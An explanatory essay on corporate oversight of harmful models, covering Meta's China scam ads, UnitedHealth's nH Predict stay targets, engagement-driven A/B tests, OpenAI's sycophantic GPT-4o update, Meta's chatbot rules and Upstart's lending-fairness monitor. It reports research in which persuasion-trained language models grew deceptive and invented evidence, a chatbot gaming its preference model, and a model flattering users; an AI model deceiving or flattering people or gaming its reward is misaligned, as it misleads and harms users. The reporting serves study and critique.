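The Chinese government blocks Facebook and Instagram at home but lets Chinese businesses advertise on them to people abroad. These businesses paid Meta $18.4 billion in 2024. Meta calculated that about 19% of its Chinese revenue came from banned ads, including those for scams, illegal gambling and pornography.

Meta sold most of these ads through 11 large agencies, whose accounts had special protection. When its systems flagged an ad from one of these accounts, Meta kept showing it until a person reviewed it, which could take days or never happen. Staff wrote that the delay gave scammers enough time to reach a huge audience.

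In 2024 Meta created a team to deal with banned ads, which fell from 19% to 9% of its revenue from China in the second half of the year. Based on 2024 sales, that drop is worth $1.8 billion a year, nearly seven times what the 0.15% guardrail would allow annually.

Late that year, Meta asked the team to pause its work. A staff document attributed this to an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck" (Mark Zuckerberg). Meta then disbanded the team and shelved other measures that had worked in internal tests. It also lifted a freeze on new Chinese ad agencies. The newly approved agencies brought in $240 million a year, half of it from ads that broke Meta's safety rules. By mid-2025, banned ads were back up to about 16% of Meta's revenue from China.

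In May 2025 Meta staff examined 800 Chinese advertising accounts that had bought $28 million of rule-breaking ads in a month. More than three-quarters of the spending came from accounts with agency protection. One employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies responsible. A colleague said no, because "the revenue impact is too high." The enforcement team instead proposed closing a small group of accounts that ran almost nothing but banned ads and accounted for $2.8 million of the $28 million. Before closing even these accounts, safety staff wanted to confirm that colleagues responsible for ad growth would not object.

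This check gave the growth staff something close to a veto over enforcement. About $34 million a year was at stake, or 0.02% of Meta's revenue. Reviewers had already looked at the accounts, so there was little doubt about the violations. Stone said the numbers in the document were not final and that Meta removed many dozens of accounts.

Meta disputes this account of the team's end. Stone said that Meta had always meant the team to be temporary, and that Zuckerberg did not order its disbanding but told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere, including in China. *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals ‘disappointing’ ad fraud epidemic* (Lazarus, 2025) reports Stone's claims that the teams had doubled their goal for reducing scams and that user reports of scam ads had fallen by well over 50% in 15 months.

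Scam reports could have fallen worldwide while banned ads from China increased, so Stone's figures and the leaked ones can both be accurate. Moving staff from one country to a worldwide effort may have prevented more harm than keeping them there. But a staff shortage does not explain why Meta let in new agencies, since keeping the freeze would have taken little work. Staff wrote that Meta lifted it to "unlock" revenue. Stone said Meta reimposed the freeze in late 2024 because of the new agencies' high rates of misconduct.

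In February 2025, managers also dropped the goal of making Chinese ads as clean as those from other countries. They decided only to "maintain the % of global harm" that came from China. Stone said the change was part of a focus on the most serious harms worldwide.

### A 1% target for nursing home stays

At the health insurer UnitedHealth, a count of days limited the staff who could correct the model. Its subsidiary naviHealth manages care after a hospital stay for members of Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to the American government's insurance for older and disabled people. NaviHealth's model, nH Predict, compares each patient with a database of six million earlier patients and predicts how long the patient will need to stay in a nursing home. The insurer saves money when patients leave sooner. If the prediction is too short and no one corrects it, the patient loses coverage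 they are still entitled to.

The job of correcting the model falls to case managers, who run it, gather medical records and recommend either more days or an end to payment. A company physician then decides. In 2022 naviHealth told case managers to keep stays within 3% of the predicted days, and in 2023 it narrowed the target to less than 1%, according to internal documents in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Casey Ross and Bob Herman of STAT*. The target applied to all of a case manager's patients together. If the model predicted a total of 100 days for ten patients, together they could stay 101.

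This leaves little room for correction. One case manager had 27 patients. If the model predicted 17 days for each, the total would be 459 days, and a 1% allowance would be 4.6 days. A nursing home association told a Senate inquiry about a patient whose predicted stay was 13.2 days but who needed intravenous medicine for another 16. Covering those 16 days would have taken more than three times that allowance, unless other patients left early.

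Even if the model were right on average, a case manager with an average mix of patients would often miss the target by chance. If the days a patient needs typically differ from the prediction by eight in either direction, the total for 27 patients typically varies by 8 × √27, or about 42 days, which is nine times the allowance. The case manager would then exceed the limit about 46% of the time.

The tightening from 3% to 1% may have been milder than it looks. The 2023 target explicitly counted short stays, in which patients soon returned to the hospital or chose to recover at home, while the 2022 document did not mention them. Short stays lower the total and leave more days for other patients.

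UnitedHealth said that naviHealth does not use the tool to deny care or give staff incentives to do so. It said that physicians make the decisions using Medicare's criteria, that the 1% target is one of several performance measures, and that naviHealth does not apply it to individual patients. The target in the documents does apply to the total, so every extra day for one patient leaves fewer for the others. A case manager worried about the total can also recommend ending payment, or decline to request an extension, before the physician sees the case.

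Former case managers said they risked discipline or dismissal if they missed the target. Amber Lynch, who lost her job in 2023, said length of stay was one of the goals she had failed to meet, but she had also missed paperwork deadlines. These accounts come from a few former employees, so they are better evidence that the pressure existed than of how many patients lost care because of it.

A Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). Because the model and the new company handling the claims arrived together, the timing doesn't show how much each contributed to the rise, which began before the 1% target existed.

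The families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, alleging that only about 0.2% of patients appealed denials and that about 90% of appealed denials were overturned. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026) traces the widely repeated claim that the model has a "90% error rate" to this allegation. Patients who appeal probably have stronger cases than most, so the figure does not measure the model's errors. If the allegation is right, though, patients reversed fewer than two denials in every thousand, and appeals cost the insurer almost nothing.

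UnitedHealth told Healthcare Dive that the suit has no merit. The judge dismissed several claims because federal law overrides them, but let the families argue that UnitedHealth broke its contracts. UnitedHealth had promised in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions about claims, so the case depends largely on whether the model replaced them.

In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over records of how it evaluated and paid the staff who recommended care, records of the savings it had expected from buying naviHealth, and its internal AI Review Board's documents about nH Predict. According to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, the families got at least part of what they wanted in six of seven categories. They did not get the model's source code, but the pay and evaluation records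 should be more useful for finding out whether staff felt free to overrule the model.

No trial is likely before the end of 2027. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the families until December 31, 2026 to ask to represent other patients and set December 6, 2027 as the approximate date for the case to be ready for trial. In August UnitedHealth asked to add a defense based on the filed-rate doctrine, which restricts lawsuits over prices that companies have filed with regulators. The families replied in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) that the company could have raised it years earlier.

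### What a budget leaves in place

A compliance officer with a veto can stop an offer however much it earns, but a team with a revenue budget can reduce harm only until the lost revenue uses up the budget. The shop's misleading offers each bring in $2,000 in sales a year, so a budget of $1 million lets the analyst block 500 of them. If she blocks the 500 worst in spring and finds another 500 just as bad in July, she has to leave those up until the next budget. She can never block an offer with sales of more than $1 million, however much harm it does.

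The budget does not change the law either. If counsel has told the directors that all 10,000 offers are illegal, the directors cannot defend the other 9,500 by saying that the safety team had used up its budget.

A revenue budget also makes it easier for staff to get approval for weaker measures. When Meta's staff proposed closing the worst Chinese accounts, they expected advertisers to move to other accounts and wrote, "It's likely the revenue will return." A ban that scammers can evade this way uses almost none of the budget, while one that keeps them out uses it up. The same happened with the ads that Meta blocked in Taiwan and showed elsewhere.

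Rob Leathern, who oversaw the verification of political advertisers at Facebook and left at the end of 2020, suggested to Lazarus that Meta could measure how often each partner's ads break the rules and drop any partner that stays above a set rate, regardless of how much revenue it brings in. This policy would have applied to agencies that Meta spared because they spent so much.

Staff with a veto have to use it one case at a time and be willing to take the blame for the lost sales. NaviHealth's physicians had the final say on every patient, but former employees said some still deferred to the model. A budget lets junior staff act immediately, without first persuading a product manager.

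A company could keep that advantage by counting only the revenue it loses from honest customers. In the threshold formula, this means keeping c and dropping r. The shop's analyst could then block any number of misleading offers, as long as she did not mistakenly block too many honest ones. The company would need to sample blocked offers to see how many were honest, and to review appeals quickly. Meta's manager already distinguished scam ads from "benign" ones in the note about the guardrail, but counted the revenue from both.

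## Launch decisions when product tests reward the misbehavior

A revenue budget restrains staff who correct a model already in use. A company can also refuse to launch the model, which is easier because no forecast includes the extra revenue yet. But the people who decide on launches rely heavily on product tests, and a model can do better on those tests because it misbehaves.

A launch review usually has two stages. Staff first test candidate models on stored examples to check their quality and safety without exposing users to them. They then A/B test the best candidates against the current model.

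Meta follows these steps for its AI characters, chatbots with invented personalities that people talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes eight versions that Meta released after the public launch in July 2024. Each had to pass automated safety checks and a review by testers who tried to provoke bad behavior. Meta typically tested a new version against the current one for seven days, giving each 10% of traffic. It judged success mainly by how regularly people used the characters and how much active users used them. Seven of the eight versions raised engagement, by up to 8.8% on the first measure and 19.4% on the second.

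This process treats safety as pass or fail, so if two versions pass, the more engaging one wins, even if it only just passed. Meta also tracked emoji use, preachy replies and unnecessary refusals, but its published list of the main measures doesn't include whether users became dependent or distressed.

Meta did worry about the twelfth version of its chatbot. Engineers had trained the chatbot to score well with a second model that predicted which replies people would prefer. The twelfth version beat the previous one in 70.7% of these predicted comparisons, but active users used it 2.9% less. Staff concluded that the chatbot had learned to exploit the predictor's mistakes, and they now treat a score above 65% as a warning. They judged the version a failure because engagement fell, so the same test would not have flagged a version that raised engagement by flattering lonely people.

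Researchers who design such tests sometimes admit that they don't measure user welfare. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026) evaluates chatbots by whether users return within six hours and how engagement changes over seven days, and it states that this target "is not user welfare".

### What a short test misses

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 26 experts from online platforms and universities. It reports that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, and that most tests in the industry last two weeks or less. Most participants thought that a change that helps the business in the short run rarely hurts it later. At Netflix, for example, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of 200 tests.

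Reversals are more common when a change affects the quality of what people see. For a random group of users, Facebook once switched off several parts of its ranking system, including those that held back clickbait and pages stuffed with ads. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts and other items, so a two-week test would have favored the clickbait. After two years, they were less active than everyone else.

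All these results concern what is good for the business, though. If fake discounts still raise sales after two years, a two-year test of sales will also favor them, and the results will include harm to customers only if the company measures it.

The shop from the earlier examples could have measured it within its two-week test by counting complaints about false prices separately. If half the visitors saw the new model, they placed about 7,700 extra orders. One buyer in twenty complains, so the shop would get 385 extra complaints if they all arrived in time. Customer service handles about 38,500 complaints from each half of the visitors in two weeks, and the two totals would typically differ by about 280 by chance, so nobody could be confident that the extra 385 came from the new model. But if only 500 complaints from each half normally concern false prices, the typical chance difference would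 be about 30, and an extra 385 would be unmistakable.

Injuries and lawsuits are harder to include because they can take months or years to appear. By then the company has usually replaced the model several times, and it may no longer be able to tell which version a victim used.

### Language models trained to win customers

A company that launches whichever version wins a test selects for anything that helps a version win, including deception. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studied similar selection in the training of two small language models, Qwen and Llama, which wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news articles.

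For each product, a model wrote two pitches. Another language model then played 20 customers with different personalities, who each chose the pitch they preferred. El and Zou trained the first model on the pitch that most customers chose. In a second method, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict what the customers thought of both pitches. They used 1,024 products for training and another 1,024 for testing, and handled the candidates and articles in the same way. The instructions told the models to be truthful. Finally, a stronger model, GPT-4o, checked the results for misbehavior. These are its findings for text feedback:

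| Share of messages with the behavior | Qwen, before and after training | Llama, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresenting the product | 0.91% → 1.27% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.70% → 7.23% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.69% → 29.87% | 23.02% → 24.97% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.66% → 4.79% | 7.78% → 5.53% |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe behavior | 1.60% → 1.86% | 0.98% → 1.37% |

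Misbehavior rose in nine of the ten comparisons, even though nobody had asked the models to misbehave. In one sales pitch, the trained model said a watch case was silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material.

The sales result is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The summary pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures appear to come from different training methods. Llama's 14% rise followed training with text feedback, after which simulated customers chose its pitches 55.9% of the time, where 50% would be a tie. The number of misleading pitches rose from 23 to about 27 out of 1,024. When GPT-4o checked the untrained model's pitches three times, it counted between 18 and 26 misleading ones, so the increase could easily be noise. Qwen's pitches became more misleading but hardly more popular, which makes it doubtful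 that deception drove sales.

El and Zou also showed people pairs of Llama's pitches, and they preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases, which confirms that the training made the pitches more attractive to humans. But the participants bought nothing, so they could not find out that the case was not silicone and return it. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with customers defined only by traits such as age and income, misrepresentation and populism rose again, election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behavior fell slightly.

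A year later, *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect in a related experiment. A language model played the prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey court. It received a fixed list of evidence and had three messages to persuade a simulated juror to convict. The researchers rewarded the model only for changing the juror's mind. With a stubborn juror who started out 10% convinced, one small model brought the juror to 59% before training and 96% afterward. The number of claims it made up rose from about one per trial to more than six. The trained models also invented more facts when selling houses or giving nutrition advice.

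Because the prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence, Wei and colleagues could identify made-up claims more reliably than in an open-ended sales pitch. They tried several remedies. Telling the model which tactics to avoid helped at first, but the effect faded as training continued. Teaching it to recognize invented evidence barely changed how often it used misleading or coercive tactics. Subtracting points for each such tactic cut their number by more than half, but the model's persuasiveness rose by only 27%, compared with about 75% when it could use any tactic. A company that adds a similar penalty to its training should expect to give up some sales.

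Short training may have little effect. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports that 50 steps of training toward business goals raised the deception rate by only two percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. Wei and colleagues trained for twice as many steps. The evidence therefore suggests that rewarding a model only for winning people over can make it more deceptive, but the size of the effect varies a great deal with the model, the audience and the training.

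### OpenAI's flattering update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them far too readily. OpenAI explained the mistake a week later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a later New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

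Engineers had made many versions of the update. Among other changes, they altered ChatGPT's memory, used newer data and added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

OpenAI put the versions with the best scores for intelligence and safety into an A/B test. Users preferred one that staff called HH and were more likely to return to it daily, four employees told the Times. OpenAI's safety tests could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with malicious users. None of its pre-launch tests measured sycophancy, though its published rules for the model discouraged it. Its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

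HH also had to go through a "vibe check", OpenAI's term for having experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves. OpenAI says that some of these hands-on testers felt the model was slightly off, but that none explicitly flagged sycophancy. Three employees told the Times, however, that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss that problem. Both accounts could be true if the team left the word out of its formal feedback. If the team did name the problem there, OpenAI overruled a more specific warning than its account suggests.

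The test results were good but the testers had doubts, and managers chose to launch HH. Neither account names the person who made the decision. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update, and his product team had come to rely on how many users returned each day or week.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users soon complained. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first public explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

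The version OpenAI restored, known as GG, was also sycophantic. Chief executive Sam Altman had just said that "the last couple of" updates were too flattering, and GG was one of them. OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep GG's improvements in math, science and coding.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy, to take hands-on testers more seriously and to let volunteers try some updates early. Its most important promise was to block a launch over problems with a model's behavior, such as deception or an unhealthy personality, even when the A/B test results looked good. Under that rule, the doubts about HH could have stopped its launch.

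Since then, OpenAI has measured both flattery and user distress. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it said sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% to less than 6% on prompts designed to provoke them. Its safety staff later examined a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, and signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15%. With 800 million weekly users, those rates would be 560,000 and 1.2 million people. Without similar figures from before the April update, no one can tell how many of these problems ChatGPT caused or made worse.

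The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine of them went to the hospital, and three died. HH was the default for only a few days, so it cannot explain most of these cases, which continued through the spring and summer. GG and other versions may have contributed, but case reports cannot establish whether they did.

OpenAI had enough users to look for such harm in an A/B test. To have a good chance of detecting a rise from 0.07% to 0.10%, it would have needed roughly 150,000 users of each version, or about one in 5,000 of its weekly users. But it had no way to measure the harm, because it was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress.

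An earlier study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had given the company a reason to look. Among 981 people recruited to use ChatGPT daily for a month, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use was not necessarily the cause, since unhappy people may talk to a chatbot more. But if a product test treats daily use as a sign of success, these people's heavy use improves the result.

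OpenAI replies that people also return because ChatGPT is useful, which is surely true of most of them. But a return rate doesn't distinguish those users from users who return for flattery, and the pressure to raise that rate has continued. In October 2025, Turley told employees that the safer model was not connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange", according to four employees. One goal was to increase daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

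### Private accounts for teenagers

Meta allegedly had an estimate of the harm when it delayed making teenagers' Instagram accounts private. Only approved followers can see a private account's posts, which makes it harder for strangers to find and contact its owner. Court filings allege that Meta explored making private accounts the default for teenagers as early as 2019, then dropped the idea because it might reduce engagement, according to Malwarebytes' *Instagram flagged explicit messages to minors in 2018* (2026).

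The figures come from a brief by plaintiffs suing Meta over harm to young users. The plaintiffs say Meta's growth team expected Instagram to lose about 1.5 million monthly teenage users because of the change. According to AllMind's summary of the brief, another internal estimate was that the change would prevent 5.4 million unwanted interactions a day. An "unwanted interaction" could range from a tiresome message to an approach by a predator.

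If both estimates were right, Meta would have prevented 3.6 unwanted interactions a day for every teenager it lost, or about 1,300 a year. Meta's staff had targets for users but no agreed figure for how many unwanted contacts outweigh one lost user. A company that never sets that figure gives the growth estimate an advantage in the decision. The brief also includes testimony from Meta staff about an "ongoing trend of not prioritizing safety", according to KOAA.

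Meta made part of the change in July 2021, when it began making new accounts private by default for users under 16. In September 2024 it introduced Teen Accounts, which are private by default, and began moving existing teenage users into them. *Teen Accounts Broken Promises* (2025), a critical report by the campaign group Fairplay, argues that Meta also wanted to persuade lawmakers that it did not need regulation. If so, legal exposure helped bring about a change that the estimate of unwanted contacts had not prompted.

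Meta denies putting growth ahead of teenagers' safety. At a trial in Oakland in August 2026, before Meta settled with the states, its lawyers tried to show that the company had recognized the risks of overuse and acted on them (Michigan Public, 2026). One example they gave was Take a Break, a message that suggests pausing after a set time on the app. An internal document showed that at one point only 1.8% of teenagers used the feature, and Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, testified that it had helped less than the company hoped. Meta turned it on by default for teenagers in late 2024.

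The argument was about defaults because an optional feature that 2% of teenagers use does little to protect the other 98%. Such a feature can also hardly reduce engagement, so a product team has little reason to oppose it.

### What a sign-off is worth

Reviewers from several departments can also approve misbehavior. Meta's lawyers, policy staff, engineers and chief ethicist approved rules that let its chatbots have romantic conversations with children, Reuters reported in an article carried by Global News. The rules, titled "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", also let the chatbots produce false medical information and help users argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

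The rules ran to more than 200 pages and defined what was acceptable, not necessarily what was "ideal or even preferable", according to Gizmodo. Among other limits, they barred chatbots from describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. So somebody had considered sexual content involving children and set the wrong limit.

It is reasonable for a document like this to set a minimum standard, because no company can write the ideal answer to every question. But a minimum standard becomes dangerous when engineers train a model to be as engaging as the rules allow. If romantic talk keeps users chatting, training will push the model toward it, and bad replies that the rules were meant to tolerate occasionally will become common without breaking them.

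Mark Zuckerberg told staff to make Meta's chatbots as engaging as possible after more cautious versions seemed "boring", according to aggregoctt's *Meta backtracks on rules letting chatbots be creepy to kids*, which cites Reuters. Meta did not comment on his role. In a letter to the company, Senator Markey's office called it inexplicable that Meta's staff had ever approved the passages about children in its chatbot rules. Meta has since removed those passages, calling them an error.

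The passages may have stayed in the document because it was so long and each department assumed another had checked them. But if the reviewers did read them, their approval suggests that this kind of review works poorly.

A reviewer's approval is informative only if she would have refused a worse rule. Suppose one proposed rule in ten is unacceptable, and that reviewers always approve the acceptable ones. If a reviewer catches 80% of the bad rules, only about 2% of the rules she approves are bad. If she catches just 20%, because her bonus or her standing depends on the product's success, about 8% are bad. That is close to the 10% among all proposed rules, so the company learns very little from her approval.

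More signatures help if the reviewers make different mistakes. Four reviewers who each independently catch 20% of the bad rules would together catch 59%. If all four hold back for the same reason, such as a chief executive who wants less boring chatbots, they will miss the same rules and together still catch only 20%. A company can check whether reviewers are holding back by looking at how often each one has refused something and what happened next. It can also put a few plainly unacceptable rules into a draft and see who objects.

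### Putting harm into the test

The shop's product team would have made a different decision if the A/B test had included the right measure of harm. The team could have checked for misbehavior immediately, without waiting for injuries or complaints, even if the damage would take years to appear. On the first day, an analyst could take 1,000 discounted offers shown to each group of visitors and compare the "was" prices with what merchants had charged. OpenAI could likewise have counted flattering replies before anyone came to depend on them.

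The shop should choose the measure and a limit before it sees the sales figures. It might decide not to launch a model if false discounts rise by more than 10%. Once the team has seen $20 million in extra sales, it will find reasons to accept 12%. The launch team should also have to show that the increase is below the limit. If the safety team must instead prove that harm has risen, a small test will nearly always favor the launch, as it did when the 385 extra complaints went undetected among all the others.

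People eventually learn to satisfy any fixed measure, as a merchant does by listing the lamp at $120 for a single day. Wei and colleagues also found that penalties reduced coercive tactics more than misleading ones. The shop therefore needs some checks that neither merchants nor engineers know in advance, and it should keep the results out of the model's training.

A limit is of little use if the product manager can waive it, so one named person outside the product team should be able to stop the launch. If the model exceeds the limit and that person allows the launch anyway, they should write down why. OpenAI's testers could object to HH but had no power to block it, and the public still does not know who overruled them. A written decision also creates evidence against the company if the model later hurts someone, which may be why some executives would rather not have one.

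A longer test costs the shop money, but the shop can choose how many visitors to expose to the fake discounts while it runs. If it launches the new model but keeps 5% of visitors on the old one for a year, it gives up only $250,000 of the $5 million gain and can compare refunds, complaints and repeat purchases between the two groups. However, the other 95% of visitors are exposed to the fake discounts during that year. If it instead gives the new model to only 5% of visitors for six months, buyers lose about $150,000 rather than the $3 million they would lose under a full launch. The shop then gives up nearly $2.4 million in profit, so a product team that answers for this year's sales will strongly prefer the first design.

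## The price of a fairer lending model at Upstart

When the shop removes a fake discount, it loses only sales it should never have made, but a lender that makes its model fairer may lose accuracy in predicting who will repay, which it has good reason to want. An outside monitor at the online lender Upstart measured how much accuracy a fairer model would lose. Eighteen months after the monitor published the result, it and the company still disagreed about whether the loss was too large.

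### How a legal question becomes one about accuracy

Courts traditionally use a three-step test to decide whether a model has an unlawful disparate impact. The plaintiff must first show that the model disproportionately harms a protected group. The lender must then show that the model serves a legitimate business need, such as predicting repayment. If the lender does, the plaintiff can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative, a different model that meets the same need with a smaller disparity between groups.

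Most lenders can show that their model predicts repayment, so the case depends on whether a fairer model is an acceptable alternative. Because engineers have already tuned the existing model to maximize the lender's own measure of accuracy, a fairer version usually scores a little worse. A judge then has to decide how much lost accuracy is too much. Federal commentary on lending rules used to refer to a need that could "reasonably be achieved as well" by other means. Some courts have required an "equally effective" alternative, a phrase that the federal housing department declined to adopt in 2013. According to Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022), neither courts nor agencies have set a numerical threshold.

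### What the monitor could see

Upstart's software predicts how likely each applicant is to default and how likely they are to repay early, which costs the lender interest. It converts these predictions into an interest rate and rejects the applicant if that rate exceeds every eligible lender's maximum. The model uses unusual data, including where applicants went to college. Upstart says this data helps people with short credit histories.

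In February 2020 an advocacy group, the Student Borrower Protection Center, reported that people who had attended historically Black or Hispanic-serving colleges paid more for Upstart loans than similar applicants from other colleges. Upstart disputed this. That December it signed an agreement with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organization. The Legal Defense Fund's *Auditing Agreement* (2020) required Upstart to pay up to $1.75 million for a monitor and barred the two groups from suing it for lending discrimination while the agreement lasted. Upstart denied any wrongdoing. The monitor was Relman Colfax, a civil rights law firm, which brought in machine-learning and statistics experts.

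Before the tests began, Upstart switched from grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores to grouping them by graduates' incomes. It also adjusted the figures so that minority-serving colleges ranked the same as other colleges on average. The monitor did not test the earlier model, so the effect of these changes is unknown.

The monitor received data on applicants and loans, a list of the model's variables, and enough information to build a working copy of the core model. It could then check promising results in Upstart's own systems. Lenders outside the mortgage business rarely know an applicant's race, so the monitor relied on estimates based on surname and neighborhood. An applicant with an estimated even chance of being Black or white counted as one half in each group. The monitor left out applicants who failed every partner bank's minimum requirements, since Upstart's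 model had not rejected them.

Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021) concluded that no single variable appeared to be a close proxy for race. A close proxy is a variable that improves predictions solely or largely because it is correlated with a protected characteristic, and the law generally treats using one as intentional discrimination. But a machine-learning model also combines variables internally, and two variables that each reveal little about race might reveal much more together. The monitor could not test those combinations.

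A model without proxies can still have a disparate impact, and Upstart's model approved Black applicants markedly less often than white applicants. It also approved women less often than men, but that gap and the differences in interest rates were too small to meet the monitor's threshold for concern.

### An approval ratio of 0.85

The monitor measured approval gaps with the adverse impact ratio, the approval rate of a protected group divided by that of the comparison group. Suppose an invented lender approves 51% of Black applicants and 60% of white applicants:

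0.51 / 0.60 = 0.85

Out of 10,000 Black applicants, the lender approves 5,100, or 900 fewer than it would at the white rate. The monitor looked for alternatives whenever the ratio was below 0.90, so this lender would fail its test but pass the 0.80 rule of thumb that American regulators developed for hiring. To reach 0.90, the lender would have to approve 54% of Black applicants, or 300 more people.

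The monitor chose the stricter threshold partly because engineers can rebuild a lending model and measure the result, while employers find it much harder to predict the effects of a new hiring test. Having any threshold also keeps trivial side effects from blocking a large improvement. In one of the monitor's examples, an alternative model raises the ratio for Black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 and lowers the ratio for women from 0.99 to 0.98. The monitor could accept this model because the ratio for women stays far above 0.90.

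A low ratio does not prove discrimination, because the groups may differ in their ability to repay. The monitor deliberately did not adjust for credit scores and similar factors, because a fairer substitute for the score might exist. The monitor had often seen similar gaps in other lenders' models. The public cannot judge how serious Upstart's gap was, because the agreement kept its exact test results confidential.

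Upstart adopted the 0.90 threshold but planned a more intensive search for ratios below 0.80. That search would use adversarial debiasing, in which a second model analyzes the disparities in the first and feeds back corrections. For ratios between 0.80 and 0.90, Upstart would use a more traditional search unless the model was overestimating the group's risk of default. It cited operating costs as the reason for treating the two ranges differently. The monitor had not validated the new method but recommended using it for every ratio below 0.90 if it worked.

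### How much accuracy is too much

The monitor looked for alternatives by dropping different combinations of variables from the model and retuning its settings. It focused on two of the resulting models, Model 2 and Model 4. Upstart measures accuracy by the size of a model's errors, so a higher score is worse. Model 2 narrowed the approval gap for Black applicants and scored 4.8 points worse than the existing model. Model 4 raised every group's ratio to at least 0.90 but scored 15.3 points worse.

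Upstart calculates this score by dividing past loans into equal parts, or folds. It trains the model on all but one fold, measures the errors on the fold it left out, and repeats this until it has tested every fold. The monitor found that the average over five folds had a standard error of 10 points. If Upstart repeated the test on similar loans, the average would land within 10 points of the original about 68% of the time. The monitor called this range the uncertainty interval. It reasoned that Upstart launches a model knowing it may be 10 points worse than measured, so the company can hardly call a fairer model inadequate for being 4.8 points worse. Model 4 fell outside the interval, and the monitor would not have recommended it.

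Upstart instead tested both models on the same folds and looked at the difference between them. These invented scores show how the two methods can disagree:

| Fold | Existing model's error | Fairer model's error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 970 | 974 | 4 |
| 2 | 990 | 996 | 6 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1,005 | 5 |
| 4 | 1,010 | 1,014 | 4 |
| 5 | 1,030 | 1,036 | 6 |
| Average | 1,000 | 1,005 | 5 |

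The fairer model is worse than the existing model on every fold. The average difference is 5, with a standard error of only about 0.4, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. This holds even though the fairer model's average of 1,005 is within one standard error (10) of the existing model's average, an interval from 990 to 1,010.

Upstart's method is the better way to find out which model is more accurate. Some folds contain loans that are hard to predict, which raises both models' errors, and comparing the models fold by fold cancels that out. Another weakness of the monitor's interval is that it shrinks as a lender tests more, and a lender's duty to Black applicants should not shrink because it ran a more thorough test. With 15 folds, the minimum Upstart uses, the interval would be about 5 points, and Model 2 would still pass, but barely. The monitor thought 5 points was probably too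 narrow, because the extra folds reuse the same loans.

Upstart's method has the opposite problem, because with enough loans even a tiny difference becomes statistically significant. A lender could therefore reject a fairer model over a loss too small for any investor to notice. The monitor warned that a lender using this standard would rarely if ever adopt an alternative, and that its testing risked becoming "window-dressing". Upstart says its approach can still reduce disparities substantially, but the monitor did not verify this.

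The lender could avoid both problems by deciding in advance how large a loss it can tolerate and using the fold-by-fold comparison to check whether the alternative stays within that limit. In the invented example, the true loss is probably between about 4 and 6 points, so the lender would accept the fairer model if its limit were 10 points and reject it if its limit were 3. Some lenders already do something similar, accepting an alternative if a standard accuracy measure falls by no more than, say, 5%, the same decline they would tolerate in an existing model before rebuilding it.

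Upstart replied that, unlike a bank, it relies on money from outside lenders and investors, who are highly sensitive to how accurately it predicts defaults and early repayment. That is a reasonable argument for a low limit, but not for a limit of zero.

The monitor also tested whether a small loss of accuracy lasts. It trained a simplified version of Upstart's model, and a fairer alternative, on loans made before December 2018. On other loans from the same years, the alternative scored 8.9 points worse. On loans from early 2019, it scored only 0.4 points worse and beat the original in two of five subsets. This suggests conditions can change enough to erase a model's advantage. But the test covered only one quarter, and it was not a true forecast because the monitor had used later loans to choose which variables to drop.

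### Who would have paid

The monitor estimated what each alternative would do to Upstart's business and to the banks and investors that fund its loans.

| Change from the existing model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Error score | 4.8 points worse | 15.3 points worse |
| Loans that applicants accept | +3.7% | +10.5% |
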